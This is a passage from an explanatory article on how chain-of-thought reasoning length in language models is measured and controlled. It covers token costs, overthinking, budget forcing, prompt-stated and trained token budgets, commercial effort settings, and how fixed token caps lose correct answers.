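# Token budgets and semantically aware length control for chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

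## What does it mean to control how long a language model reasons?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. The working may be as short as a paragraph or as long as a novella, depending on the question, and the person asking often cannot predict the length. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) uses the term "reasoning control" for any intervention that can change how much working a model produces before its final answer.

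Some controls set a length limit and act when the output reaches it, regardless of how far the reasoning has progressed. Others, called semantically aware controls, use the content or structure of the reasoning, for instance by stopping once the answer stops changing.

### Tokens, and what each one costs

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens of English text come to roughly 75 words.

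The model produces its tokens one at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so longer reasoning takes more time. Jin (2026) notes in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* that generating tokens in sequence also leaves much of the hardware idle when few requests run at once.

Later tokens also take more work than early ones. Each new token requires a full pass through the model, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) explains, and during that pass the model reads the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far. Because the cache grows with every token, the total work of reading it grows with the square of the length, according to *ZoomR* (2026), so doubling the length of the reasoning takes about four times as much of this work.

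OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output, even though customers never see them, and reports that a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per request. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a standard rate of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so 300 reasoning tokens cost $0.015 and 30,000 cost $1.50. Reasoning can make up most of the output, as in a sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, where it accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens.

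The written-out reasoning is called the chain of thought. Researchers first obtained it with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train models to produce it without such a prompt, and usually to keep it separate from the answer. In the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an opening tag marks the start of the reasoning, a closing tag marks its end, and the answer follows. The text between the tags is the thinking section. A model normally writes the closing tag when it finishes reasoning, but because the tag is ordinary text, the software running the model can also insert it early to end the reasoning. This early insertion is half of the technique known as budget forcing.

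### Overthinking

Reasoning length needs control partly because models don't reliably stop when they are done. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached the answer after 39 tokens, but then broke the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, and tried binary and Roman numerals, among other methods. It solved the problem 13 times and used 901 tokens, about 4% of them to reach the answer the first time.

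Overthinking means continuing to reason after it has stopped helping. Models overthink serious questions as well as silly ones. On three sets of school and competition math problems, Chen and colleagues looked at the responses from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 that contained a correct answer somewhere. In more than 92% of them, the first solution was already correct, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The models produced more repeat solutions for the easier problems than for the hard ones.

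These figures treat everything after the first correct answer as waste, but identifying that answer requires the answer key. A model that has just written "5" doesn't have the key, and rechecking would be reasonable on a harder problem. The figures do show that rechecking seldom changed the outcome on these problems.

Extra reasoning sometimes makes the outcome worse. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, where the extra reasoning leaves a correct answer in place, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it. They split each chain of thought at its line breaks, had the model answer from every partial chain, and recorded where the correct answer first appeared and whether the model still gave it at the end. Harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24%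 of free-form questions. Most of the models processed images as well as text, but the pattern also appeared in text-only models.

Stopping each chain at the first point where it reached a correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average. No real system could do this, because finding that point requires the answer key. The procedure also counts any correct answer along the way, including a lucky guess. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the effect, since guessing should succeed more often in multiple choice, where the effect was smaller. The result is best read as an upper limit on what better stopping could gain.

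### Three places to intervene

Developers can control how long a language model reasons during generation, through the prompt, or through training. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) groups methods the same way, under the headings output, input and model.

**During decoding.** The software that runs the token-by-token loop described above can end it at any point. The crudest method is a hard cap on total output. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, it may give no answer, and OpenAI warns customers that they can pay for reasoning and receive no visible output. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when they first try these models. A forced close limits only the thinking section. When that section reaches its limit, the software inserts the closing tag, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. Early exit also ends the thinking section, but does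 so when a signal indicates that more reasoning will not change the answer.

None of this requires retraining, but some of it requires access to the reasoning text. OpenAI does not return that text to customers, so an outside developer can cap the output of its models but cannot use the reasoning to decide when to stop.

A user can control reasoning length through the prompt or a setting. In the prompt, the user can ask the model to be brief or give it a requested budget, a target length that the model may not keep to. Commercial services increasingly offer an effort setting, a coarse choice such as low, medium or high that leaves the number of tokens to the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the guide for its Claude models, describes effort as "soft guidance". At the low setting, Claude skips the thinking section on simple tasks, and at high, the default, it almost always thinks. Anthropic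 advises customers to lower the effort before rewording the prompt, since the effect of an instruction can depend on its exact wording.

Developers can use training to shorten a model's natural length, which is the number of tokens it uses when nothing stops it. One way is to train it on shorter examples. Chen and colleagues had QwQ answer training questions several times, removed redundant solutions from the correct responses, and trained the model to prefer the trimmed versions. On a set of 500 competition problems, its output became 48.6% shorter with no loss of accuracy. The other way is reinforcement learning, which also helps explain why the chains became so long.

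In the form of reinforcement learning relevant here, the model attempts a question with a checkable answer, such as a math problem or a programming task with tests. A program checks the attempt and assigns a reward, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes rewarded attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, with an added reward for using the tags correctly but none for length. The responses still grew steadily longer, while accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

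The algorithm was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the rest of its group. (DeepSeek used 16 per question.) The score that drives learning, the advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how far a single update can move the model. In a group of four answers, for example, two might be right and two wrong. A length penalty is a deduction that grows with the response's length, in this example by 0.1 for every 400 tokens.

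| Sampled answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Reward with length penalty | Advantage with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 400 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.18 |
| B, correct | 1,200 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.7 | +0.78 |
| C, wrong | 400 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.1 | −0.78 |
| D, wrong | 1,200 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

The penalty makes training favor the shorter of the two correct answers, A and B, instead of treating them equally, as intended. But suppose the question is easy and all four answers are correct, with the same lengths as before. The rewards are then 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7. After division by the standard deviation, the two longer answers get an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong answer got without the penalty, even though their rewards are only 0.2 lower than those of the shorter answers. Dr. GRPO, one of the later variants listed in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*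 (2025), drops that division, and *SmartThinker* (2026) adjusts the weight of the length reward to avoid punishing correct answers by mistake.

The advantage also applies to the whole response, so if B contains 400 tokens of argument and 800 of repetition, the penalty applies equally to both. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls the result "indiscriminate compression".

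A shorter chain of thought is weak evidence that length control has worked well, wherever the control acts. Carlon and colleagues point out that the shorter chain may show only that the model stopped sooner.

### A cut inside the argument and a stop after it

The following small problem illustrates the difference between counting tokens and reading the reasoning. It uses round numbers and is not evidence about any actual model.

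A hall has 18 rows of 24 seats. The manager gives a quarter of the seats to guests for free and sells two-thirds of the rest at $15 each. Hiring the hall costs $1,200. What is the profit? Suppose a model reasons as follows, using 40 tokens per step.

| Part of the reasoning | What the model writes | Tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 18 × 24 = 432 seats | 40 |
| Step 2 | A quarter is 108, which leaves 324 for sale | 80 |
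| Step 3 | Two-thirds of 324 is 216 tickets | 120 |
| Step 4 | 216 × 10 = 2,160 and 216 × 5 = 1,080, so sales bring in $3,240 | 160 |
| Step 5 | 3,240 − 1,200 = 2,040, so the profit is $2,040 | 200 |
| Check | "Wait, let me check that", then the same five steps and the same result | 400 |

A limit of 140 tokens would fall inside step 4, just after the model has written 216 × 10 = 2,160. Under a hard cap, the model would give no answer. Under a forced close, it would have to answer, and it might finish the multiplication correctly as it did so. But it might also take 2,160 for the income, subtract the hire and answer $960. That answer would be wrong because the multiplication was unfinished, even though everything the model had written up to the limit was correct.

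Stopping after step 5 saves 200 tokens and loses only a check that repeats earlier work. A fixed limit of 200 tokens would have worked just as well on this problem, but nobody can know that limit until the model has solved the problem, and the next question may need 60 tokens or 6,000.

A content-based stop can also cut off a useful check. If the model had written $3,420 in step 4, the check would have been the most valuable part of the output. At token 200, however, the correct and incorrect solutions look much the same, since both are complete arguments that end in a definite result. A stopping rule has to find some sign that distinguishes them.

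The term "semantically aware" covers methods that vary widely in how closely they examine the reasoning. The shallowest detect the word "Wait". This is a somewhat useful signal, because DeepSeek saw a sudden rise in the word during R1-Zero's training, in passages where the model was rechecking its work. But "Wait" can introduce an idle repeat as easily as a real correction. Caldarella and colleagues split the text at line breaks, which lets a program count steps instead of tokens but doesn't show how much any step contributes. Other methods ask the model for its answer at intervals and check whether it keeps changing.

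The most ambitious methods try to estimate what each step contributes. In the hall problem, each of the first five steps uses the result of the one before or supplies the next, while no step uses the check. Jin trained a model to mark this kind of dependence as it writes, so that the software can drop steps from memory once the rest of the reasoning no longer needs them. This saves memory without changing the length of the written reasoning, but it shows that a method can track how steps depend on each other instead of only detecting a word. Results for a program that searches for "Wait" are therefore very weak evidence about one that traces which steps the answer depends on.

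## How are token budgets set and enforced, and do models keep to them?

A developer can enforce a token budget in the software that runs a model or state it in the text the model reads. A software limit is almost guaranteed to hold, regardless of how it affects the answer. A stated budget is much less reliable because models tend to exceed small budgets and not use up large ones. Training helps models keep to stated budgets, but not enough to make the software limit redundant.

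### The hard cap

The developer sends a hard cap on total output with each request. The cap does not affect the model's calculations, so the model writes the same text it would write without one, and the output is cut off if it reaches the cap.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how often responses hit a token cap. On 1,319 grade-school math problems, the open model Qwen3-8B hit a 256-token cap in 59.2% of responses, a 512-token cap in 3.0% and a 1,024-token cap in 0.2%. In a separate run with the thinking section switched on and a 256-token cap, the model spent every token on reasoning and never wrote an answer. A cap that suits a model without a thinking section can therefore be useless for the same model with one. Verma advises reporting the share of responses that hit the cap alongside any published test score, because a low score may reflect the cap more than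 the model.

Anthropic labels responses that reached the cap, and suggests raising the cap if the question needed the reasoning or lowering the effort setting if it didn't. The cap applies to each request, and a single task can take many requests when Claude uses tools, so the cap does not limit the cost of the whole task.

### Budget forcing

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known version of the forced close as half of a technique called budget forcing. The researchers trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 examples of written-out reasoning, then used two interventions to control how long it thought.

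Forcing the closing tag enforces a maximum length, and the software can add "Final Answer:" after the tag. An answer always followed the tag in the training examples, so an answer is the most likely continuation even if the reasoning stops halfway.

To enforce a minimum, the software suppresses the closing tag if the model produces it too early, and appends "Wait" to the reasoning. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to finish. After the added "Wait", it reread the question and counted three.

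Suppressing the tag up to six times raised the model's score on a 30-problem competition from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems. The gain then flattened out, and the researchers warn that too much suppression can send the model into repetitive loops. However, *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) found that suppressing the tag lowered accuracy in almost all its tests on models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

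Muennighoff and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well a method keeps to a budget:

control = runs whose length stayed within the limits ÷ all runs.

Budget forcing kept to the token limit in 100% of runs, while stating the limit in the prompt worked in 40%, or two runs out of five. Budget forcing guarantees this result because the software doesn't let the thinking section go past the maximum. Other methods can also reach 100%, but with drawbacks. One is to generate complete responses and discard them until one is short enough, which took an average of 655 attempts when the limit was 3,500 tokens.

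A forced close usually works alongside a hard cap. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), for example, closed the thinking section at various budgets but also capped total output at about 32,000 tokens. Reasoning tokens counted toward both limits, so the answer could use only the tokens left under the cap.

### Counters inside the serving software

Budget forcing began as a research technique but is now built into software that companies use to run models. In vLLM, an open-source example, operators can set a thinking budget for each request. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, the software counts tokens from the opening tag and forces the closing tag when the count reaches the budget.

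The forcing happens at the point where the software picks the next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

At the token limit, vLLM replaces the closing tag's score with 1,000,000,000, which is so far above any ordinary score that the tag's probability is effectively 1. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes achieving the same result by setting every other token's score to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero and leaves only the tag.

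The operator can also place a sentence before the tag. The example in vLLM's documentation is "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now." The software forces these words into the thinking section one token at a time, and the model then continues as if it had written them. The sentence is meant to end the reasoning more naturally than a tag alone, which could interrupt a calculation.

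A working counter has to deal with some awkward cases:

- Many models receive the opening tag as part of the prompt. A counter that waited for the model to write the tag would never start, so the software has to check whether the thinking section is already open. vLLM also counts any reasoning that the prompt already contains.
- A model may open a second thinking section after the software has closed the first. vLLM closes the second one immediately, because the budget is gone.
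- Operators often speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a cheap method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. The limit can then fall in the middle of a draft. The release notes for version 0.21.0 of vLLM list support for thinking budgets under speculative decoding as new, so operators of earlier versions could not count on the two working together.

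The last case is a reminder that even a "hard" limit depends on ordinary software doing its job.

A counter can also try to avoid cutting the model off mid-sentence. According to NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, the company's serving software checks for a line break when the budget runs out. If there isn't one yet, it allows up to 10% more tokens so that the model can finish its sentence. In the hall problem, a limit of 140 tokens would be extended by 14 tokens to 154. Step 4 ends at token 160, so the tag would still land inside the multiplication. A limit of 150 would be extended by 15 tokens, enough to reach the end of the step. Because the extension is a percentage of the budget, small budgets get the least protection. The argument may also be unfinished at a line break, which marks only the end of a sentence or step.

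*Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) gradually steers the model toward finishing within its token budget instead of suddenly cutting off its reasoning. For each candidate next token, a small added network uses the model's internal state to predict a probability distribution over how much more reasoning would follow. The software uses this distribution to calculate the chance that the reasoning will end within the remaining budget, then combines that chance with the model's own score for the token.

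Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "Alternatively" a probability of 60% and "Therefore" 40%, and the added network estimates a 20% chance of finishing on time after the first and 90% after the second. If the software multiplies the two numbers for each word, it gets 0.12 and 0.36, which rescale to 25% and 75%, so "Therefore" becomes the likelier word. The main model needs no retraining, but the method only shifts probabilities, so a developer who needs a guaranteed limit still has to add a counter.

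### Asking the model to keep to a budget

Customers who can't change the serving software can state a token budget in the prompt. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this approach, added a limit such as "and use less than 50 tokens" to the standard prompt "Let's think step by step".

On one word problem, GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens without a budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. All three answers were correct. Both budgets shortened the response, but the model exceeded both, and the stricter one produced the longer response. Han and colleagues call this pattern "token elasticity". They attribute it to the model ignoring a limit that is too tight to meet and going back to reasoning at length.

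One way to set a plausible budget is to have the model first estimate how many tokens the question needs, then put that estimate in the prompt. This cut token use by 67% on average and reduced accuracy by less than 3%. That is a good result for a change of prompt, but it shows only that a stated budget can shorten responses, which is easier than getting the model to keep to the budget.

Reasoning models have done worse at keeping to a token budget. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) requested ceilings between 0 and 8,192 thinking tokens and measured how many the models used. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens at every setting, including zero. With a ceiling of 1,024, R1 went over on 79% of calls and Qwen3 on 52%. These ceilings were settings sent to the companies hosting the models, so some of the overruns may have happened because the hosts didn't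 enforce them.

Verma removed that uncertainty by putting the budget in the prompt and running the models directly. Verma tested two Qwen3 models on grade-school math problems, with five runs for each combination.

| Model | Requested tokens | Average tokens used | Difference from request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
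| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

If the budget is a maximum, a model that uses fewer tokens than a generous budget allows has still kept to it. But at a budget of 256, Qwen3-8B went over on 82.5% of the problems. Verma concludes that each model moves toward a length determined by the problem. That seems a little too strong, since Qwen3-8B used 70% more tokens when the requested budget was four times as large. The request had some influence, but far too little to control the number of tokens used.

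Carlon and colleagues found that a stated token limit had even less influence on harder questions. They gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that stated a limit and asked it to be concise, then raised the limit in stages from 512 to 16,384 tokens. On graduate-level science questions, the median reasoning length rose only from 3,740.5 to 3,925 tokens.

They summarized how reasoning length responded to the limit as a slope on logarithmic scales. The slope would be 1 if length rose in proportion to the limit and 0 if the limit had no effect. It was 0.012 on the science questions, which means that doubling the limit lengthened the reasoning by less than 1%. A rough version of the same calculation on Verma's averages gives about 0.38 for Qwen3-8B and 0.25 for the larger model. The models, prompts and questions all differed, so it isn't clear which accounts for the gap.

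Carlon and colleagues' results also show that compliance rates can be misleading. The model kept within the 512-token limit on 1.9% of the science questions and within the 16,384-token limit on 99.2%, but it had barely changed its behavior. The larger limit was above the length it would have used anyway.

Instructions in plain words worked better than numerical budgets. On a second set of questions, an instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer cut the median length from 1,083 to 679 tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly found that telling their model to think for a long time could make it think longer, although it could not reliably count tokens. A plausible explanation is that a model has been trained on many brief and lengthy explanations, but the text it is writing doesn't show how many tokens it has used.

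### Training models to follow a budget

Reinforcement learning can attach a reward to the number in the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this with a small model that could already reason about math. They added an instruction of the form "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training question, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model with GRPO and this reward:

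reward = C − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − tokens used|,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3. A correct answer that misses by more than about 3,333 tokens scores below a wrong answer of exactly the right length, though few responses can miss by that much when the targets stop at 4,000.

This version, L1-Exact, learns to fill the requested length even when a shorter response would do. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum:

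reward = C × clip(α × (requested tokens − tokens used) + 0.5, 0, 1).

The constant α sets how much each token changes the reward, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A wrong answer now earns nothing at any length. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly at the limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. The reward falls gradually past the limit so that GRPO can still favor the overlong answers closest to it.

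L1-Exact's responses to math problems had an average length within about 3% of the request. On other questions, such as law-school admission tests and general knowledge, the error was 20–40%, with the larger errors mostly at high budgets on questions that needed little reasoning. The 3% figure can understate how far individual responses miss, because Aggarwal and Welleck averaged the lengths before comparing them with the target, so long and short responses can cancel out. If half the responses to a 1,000-token request used 500 tokens and half used 1,500, the error would be zero. They also plotted the individual lengths, which usually fell close to the target, but a customer who pays for each response needs to know how large the misses are.

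L1 is given its token budget only once, at the start, and still has to keep track of its own length. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the model reminders as it generates. Their software divides the budget into eighths and inserts a special token at each division, so a model with a 4,000-token budget gets a reminder every 500 tokens. The same eight markers work for any budget. In their tests, this worked better than reminders at fixed intervals, and a reminder every 250 tokens worked better than one every 50.

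The model first has to learn what the markers mean. Wen and colleagues took 41,000 solved problems, gave each a budget slightly above the length of its solution and inserted the markers at the right places. After training on these examples, they used GRPO with a reward in three parts:

reward = 0.7 × (correct answer) + 0.15 × (correct format) + 0.15 × L,

L = max(1 − γ × ((budget − tokens used) ÷ budget)², 0).

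The first two parts are each 1 or 0. The factor γ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for a response over it, so L falls slowly below the budget and steeply above it, reaching zero at 25% over. The table below applies the three rewards to a request for 2,000 tokens, assuming that α in L1-Max is also 0.0003 and that every response has the correct format.

| Response | L1-Exact | L1-Max | BudgetThinker |
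|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 2,500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

L1-Exact penalizes a response equally for being 1,000 tokens too short or 1,000 too long. L1-Max gives the shorter of two correct answers a higher reward, unless both already earn the maximum. BudgetThinker penalizes unused budget only slightly, and its penalty for going over budget stops growing once a response is 25% over. Its length term is small enough that a wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one.

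Wen and colleagues trained with a budget of 6,000 tokens, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and finally a mixture. They tested a small model on 500 competition math problems. It finished within the budget, without being cut off, on 79.8% of problems at 2,000 tokens, 95.4% at 4,000, 95.0% at 6,000 and 97.2% at 10,000. Practice with small budgets made a large difference, since the figure at 2,000 was only 47.0% after the first stage.

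Even so, one response in five overran the tightest of these budgets. When that happened in the researchers' tests, the software ended the reasoning and gave the model 50 tokens for its answer. Training a model to keep to its budget thus reduces how often the software has to intervene, which may matter a good deal for accuracy, but a developer with a strict limit still needs the software. The two projects' results don't show which kind of training works better, because L1's 3% is an error in average length, while BudgetThinker's percentages are the share of responses that finished within budget.

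### What commercial services offer

Anthropic used to let customers set a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the number as "a target rather than a strict cap" and says Claude may stop well before reaching it. The page also says that the number goes into the prompt, so it is a requested budget in the sense used here. Customers might reasonably take it for a limit, though, because they enter it in a separate field.

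Anthropic has since dropped thinking budgets. The Claude 4.6 models still accept one, though Anthropic discourages its use, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject the request with an error. Customers instead choose an effort setting: low, medium, high, xhigh or max. The default is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. No setting guarantees that Claude will think before it answers, but total output still has a hard cap.

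Google made a similar change with Gemini 3, replacing a numerical thinking budget with thinking levels. Customers who send a numerical budget to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 may get an effort level instead without noticing. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* reports that GPT-5.1 used an average of 116 to 118 thinking tokens whether the requested ceiling was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192, and attributes this to a conversion step that turned all three numbers into the same effort level. Anyone comparing budgets through such a service has to check how many tokens the model actually used.

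Developers who run open models have more choice. NVIDIA offers both a reasoning budget, which its software enforces, and a low-effort option, which it calls "a soft, advisory hint" that does not limit the number of reasoning tokens. It recommends the budget when developers need strict control over length, and the low-effort option when they would merely prefer shorter reasoning.

An effort setting has an advantage over a fixed number of tokens because it lets the model use few tokens on an easy question and many on a hard one. It is not evidence that the model follows its own argument and stops when the argument is complete. Anthropic says that Claude judges the complexity of each request, but that judgment is about the question and could be independent of how the reasoning develops.

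Carlon and colleagues studied what effort settings change in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open OpenAI models with trained effort levels. For each question, they cut the high-effort reasoning at the length where the low- or medium-effort reasoning had ended, and compared the answers the model would give from each. The lower-effort answers were 14.5–26.3 percentage points more accurate, mainly because the lower-effort reasoning had finished and the high-effort reasoning usually had not. When they cut both at the same length before either had finished, the differences were smaller and went in both directions. Lower effort seems mostly to make these models commit to an answer sooner. A model could learn to do that by recognizing when its argument is complete, or just by learning to write shorter arguments.

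## Why does cutting reasoning at a fixed token count lose correct answers?

A fixed token limit can lose a correct answer in three ways. The output may end before the model writes an answer, the model may answer from unfinished reasoning, or it may keep reasoning inside the answer after the reasoning section is forcibly closed. Most studies report only the total drop in accuracy, which combines all three, although each needs a different remedy. Missing answers, which are the easiest to prevent, made up about 70% of the loss in the experiment that comes closest to separating these causes.

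### Outputs that end before the answer

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a token cap losing a correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was asked to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy a certain equation. The correct count is 117. The model factored the equation within a few hundred tokens, then repeated the same work many times. It eventually wrote 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, but it reached the hard cap of 8,192 tokens while stating its answer, and the output ended at "Therefore, answer is 11". The scoring program found no valid answer and marked the problem wrong.

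On another problem, the same model used all 8,192 tokens substituting values into an equation and was still not close to an answer. A few more tokens would have been enough for the first response but probably not for the second.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning and answer share one cap. They tested Qwen3-8B with and without a thinking section on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, using the same hard cap on total output in both modes.

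| Hard cap | Mode | Responses that finished | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Non-thinking | 88.8% | 146 | 87.5% |
| 256 | Thinking | 1.4% | 255 | 18.0% |
| 512 | Non-thinking | 99.7% | 152 | 93.1% |
| 512 | Thinking | 37.4% | 460 | 56.9% |

Every response either finishes under the cap or runs into it, so the overall accuracy has two parts:

accuracy = (share finished × accuracy of finished responses) + (share cut × accuracy of cut responses).

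For the thinking mode at 512 tokens, this gives

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%.

In round numbers, 493 responses finished and 488 of them were right, while 826 hit the cap and 263 of those were right.

The equation holds for any test with a cap, so its match with the observed 56.9% doesn't confirm a theory. It does show that nearly all the errors are among the responses that hit the cap. That alone doesn't prove that the cap caused them, because short chains of thought tend to come from easy problems, and the model might have failed the harder ones anyway. But the same model reached 93.1% with a cap of 2,048 tokens, when about 93% of its responses finished, so it could solve most of the problems it missed at 512 tokens.

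Nie and colleagues' scoring program counted 31.8% of the cut responses as correct. It looked for a marked answer and, if it found none, took the last number in the output. In the hall problem, that rule would return 2,160 at token 140, which is wrong, and 2,040 at token 200, which is right. Some models had probably reached their answer and were still checking it when they were cut off. The program also counted a response as finished only if it used less than 95% of the cap, so a few of the "cut" responses may have been complete. A customer would not have a program to extract an answer from a cut response. If every cut response counts as unanswered, accuracy at 512 tokens falls to 37.0%.

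DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model from another family, was also sensitive to the cap. When Nie and colleagues raised it from 256 to 512 tokens, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.9% to 59.6%, and the share of responses that needed an extra prompt to produce an answer fell from 85.2% to 13.0%. Doubling the cap again to 1,024 tokens added only 4.2 points, so most of the remaining errors had little to do with length.

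### Non-thinking mode still writes out its working

Qwen3-8B almost certainly writes out its working in non-thinking mode too, although Nie and colleagues call that mode "direct-answer". Its responses there averaged about 150 tokens, and the answer to a grade-school problem takes only a few. The 36.2-point gap between the two modes therefore doesn't show that the model does better on these problems without reasoning.

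With tighter caps, the non-thinking mode scored 3.0% at 32 tokens, 12.0% at 64 and 54.5% at 128 on a sample of 200 problems. A model that stated its answer straight away would have lost little accuracy at 32 tokens, so the non-thinking mode must also be writing out reasoning first. The experiment therefore compares a short chain of thought that fits under the cap with a long one that usually doesn't. It provides evidence about the effect of length, but little about whether reasoning helps.

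### The crossover budget

Thinking catches up once the cap is high enough. Nie and colleagues call the point where the two modes tie the crossover budget, and their equation gives the share of responses that must finish for the modes to be level. Setting the thinking accuracy equal to the non-thinking accuracy and rearranging gives

share that must finish = (non-thinking accuracy − accuracy of cut responses) ÷ (accuracy of finished responses − accuracy of cut responses).

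With the figures at 512 tokens, the share of thinking responses that must finish for the two modes to tie is (93.1 − 31.8) ÷ (99.0 − 31.8), or 91%. If every cut response counts as wrong, the share is 93.1 ÷ 99.0, or 94%. The modes actually tied at around 2,048 tokens, where about 93% of the thinking responses finished.

A cap that looks reasonable can therefore lose many correct answers. To fit nearly all of Qwen3-8B's chains on GSM8K, the cap has to be almost four times the median length. Half the chains were shorter than about 540 tokens, so a developer who looked at typical lengths might choose a cap of only 600 or 700. Even where the thinking and non-thinking modes tied, thinking used 744 tokens on average, against 153 without it.

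On harder tests, thinking overtakes non-thinking at a different token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, non-thinking led by 68.4% to 54.8% at 2,048 tokens, but thinking led by 71.0% to 68.6% at 4,096. On five sets of non-mathematical puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, thinking overtook non-thinking between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and led by 86.0% to 75.1% at 2,048.

The swing was largest on a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them. With 256 tokens, the non-thinking mode scored 88.8% and the thinking mode 0.8%. With 2,048 tokens, the non-thinking mode scored 94.8% and the thinking mode 99.2%. The longer reasoning helped only when the token budget was large enough to fit all of it.

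A developer can estimate the crossover from a small trial. In 20 trials of 50 GSM8K problems each, Nie and colleagues predicted accuracy at a range of caps with an average error of about 3.5 percentage points. The predictions are less accurate when the new cap is far from the tested one, because the accuracy of truncated responses also changes. On MATH-500, that accuracy rose from 17.8% at 1,024 tokens to 36.5% at 2,048, and the prediction was off by about 12 percentage points.

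The estimate also applies only to one way of prompting the model. Without a thinking section, Qwen3-8B hit a 256-token cap on 11.2% of the GSM8K problems in this study and on 59.2% in Verma's, most likely because the prompts differed.

Nie and colleagues also conclude that larger models lose more to a cap. At 512 tokens, the gap between the modes was 36.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 77.1 for Qwen3.5-27B. Their other results point to a different explanation:

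| Model | Gap between modes at 512 tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B (120 problems only) | 38.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.1 points |

The gap barely changes with model size within either generation, but it doubles from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. Longer chains probably explain the increase, since the median was 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B. A cap that suited one model may be far too tight for a newer model of the same size.

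### Giving the answer its own budget

If the problem is a missing answer, the obvious remedy is to reserve tokens for it. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 30 open models. In one condition, the model wrote until it hit the limit. In the other, the software interrupted it 25 tokens early, inserted a message beginning "Time's Up!" and left those 25 tokens for the final answer.

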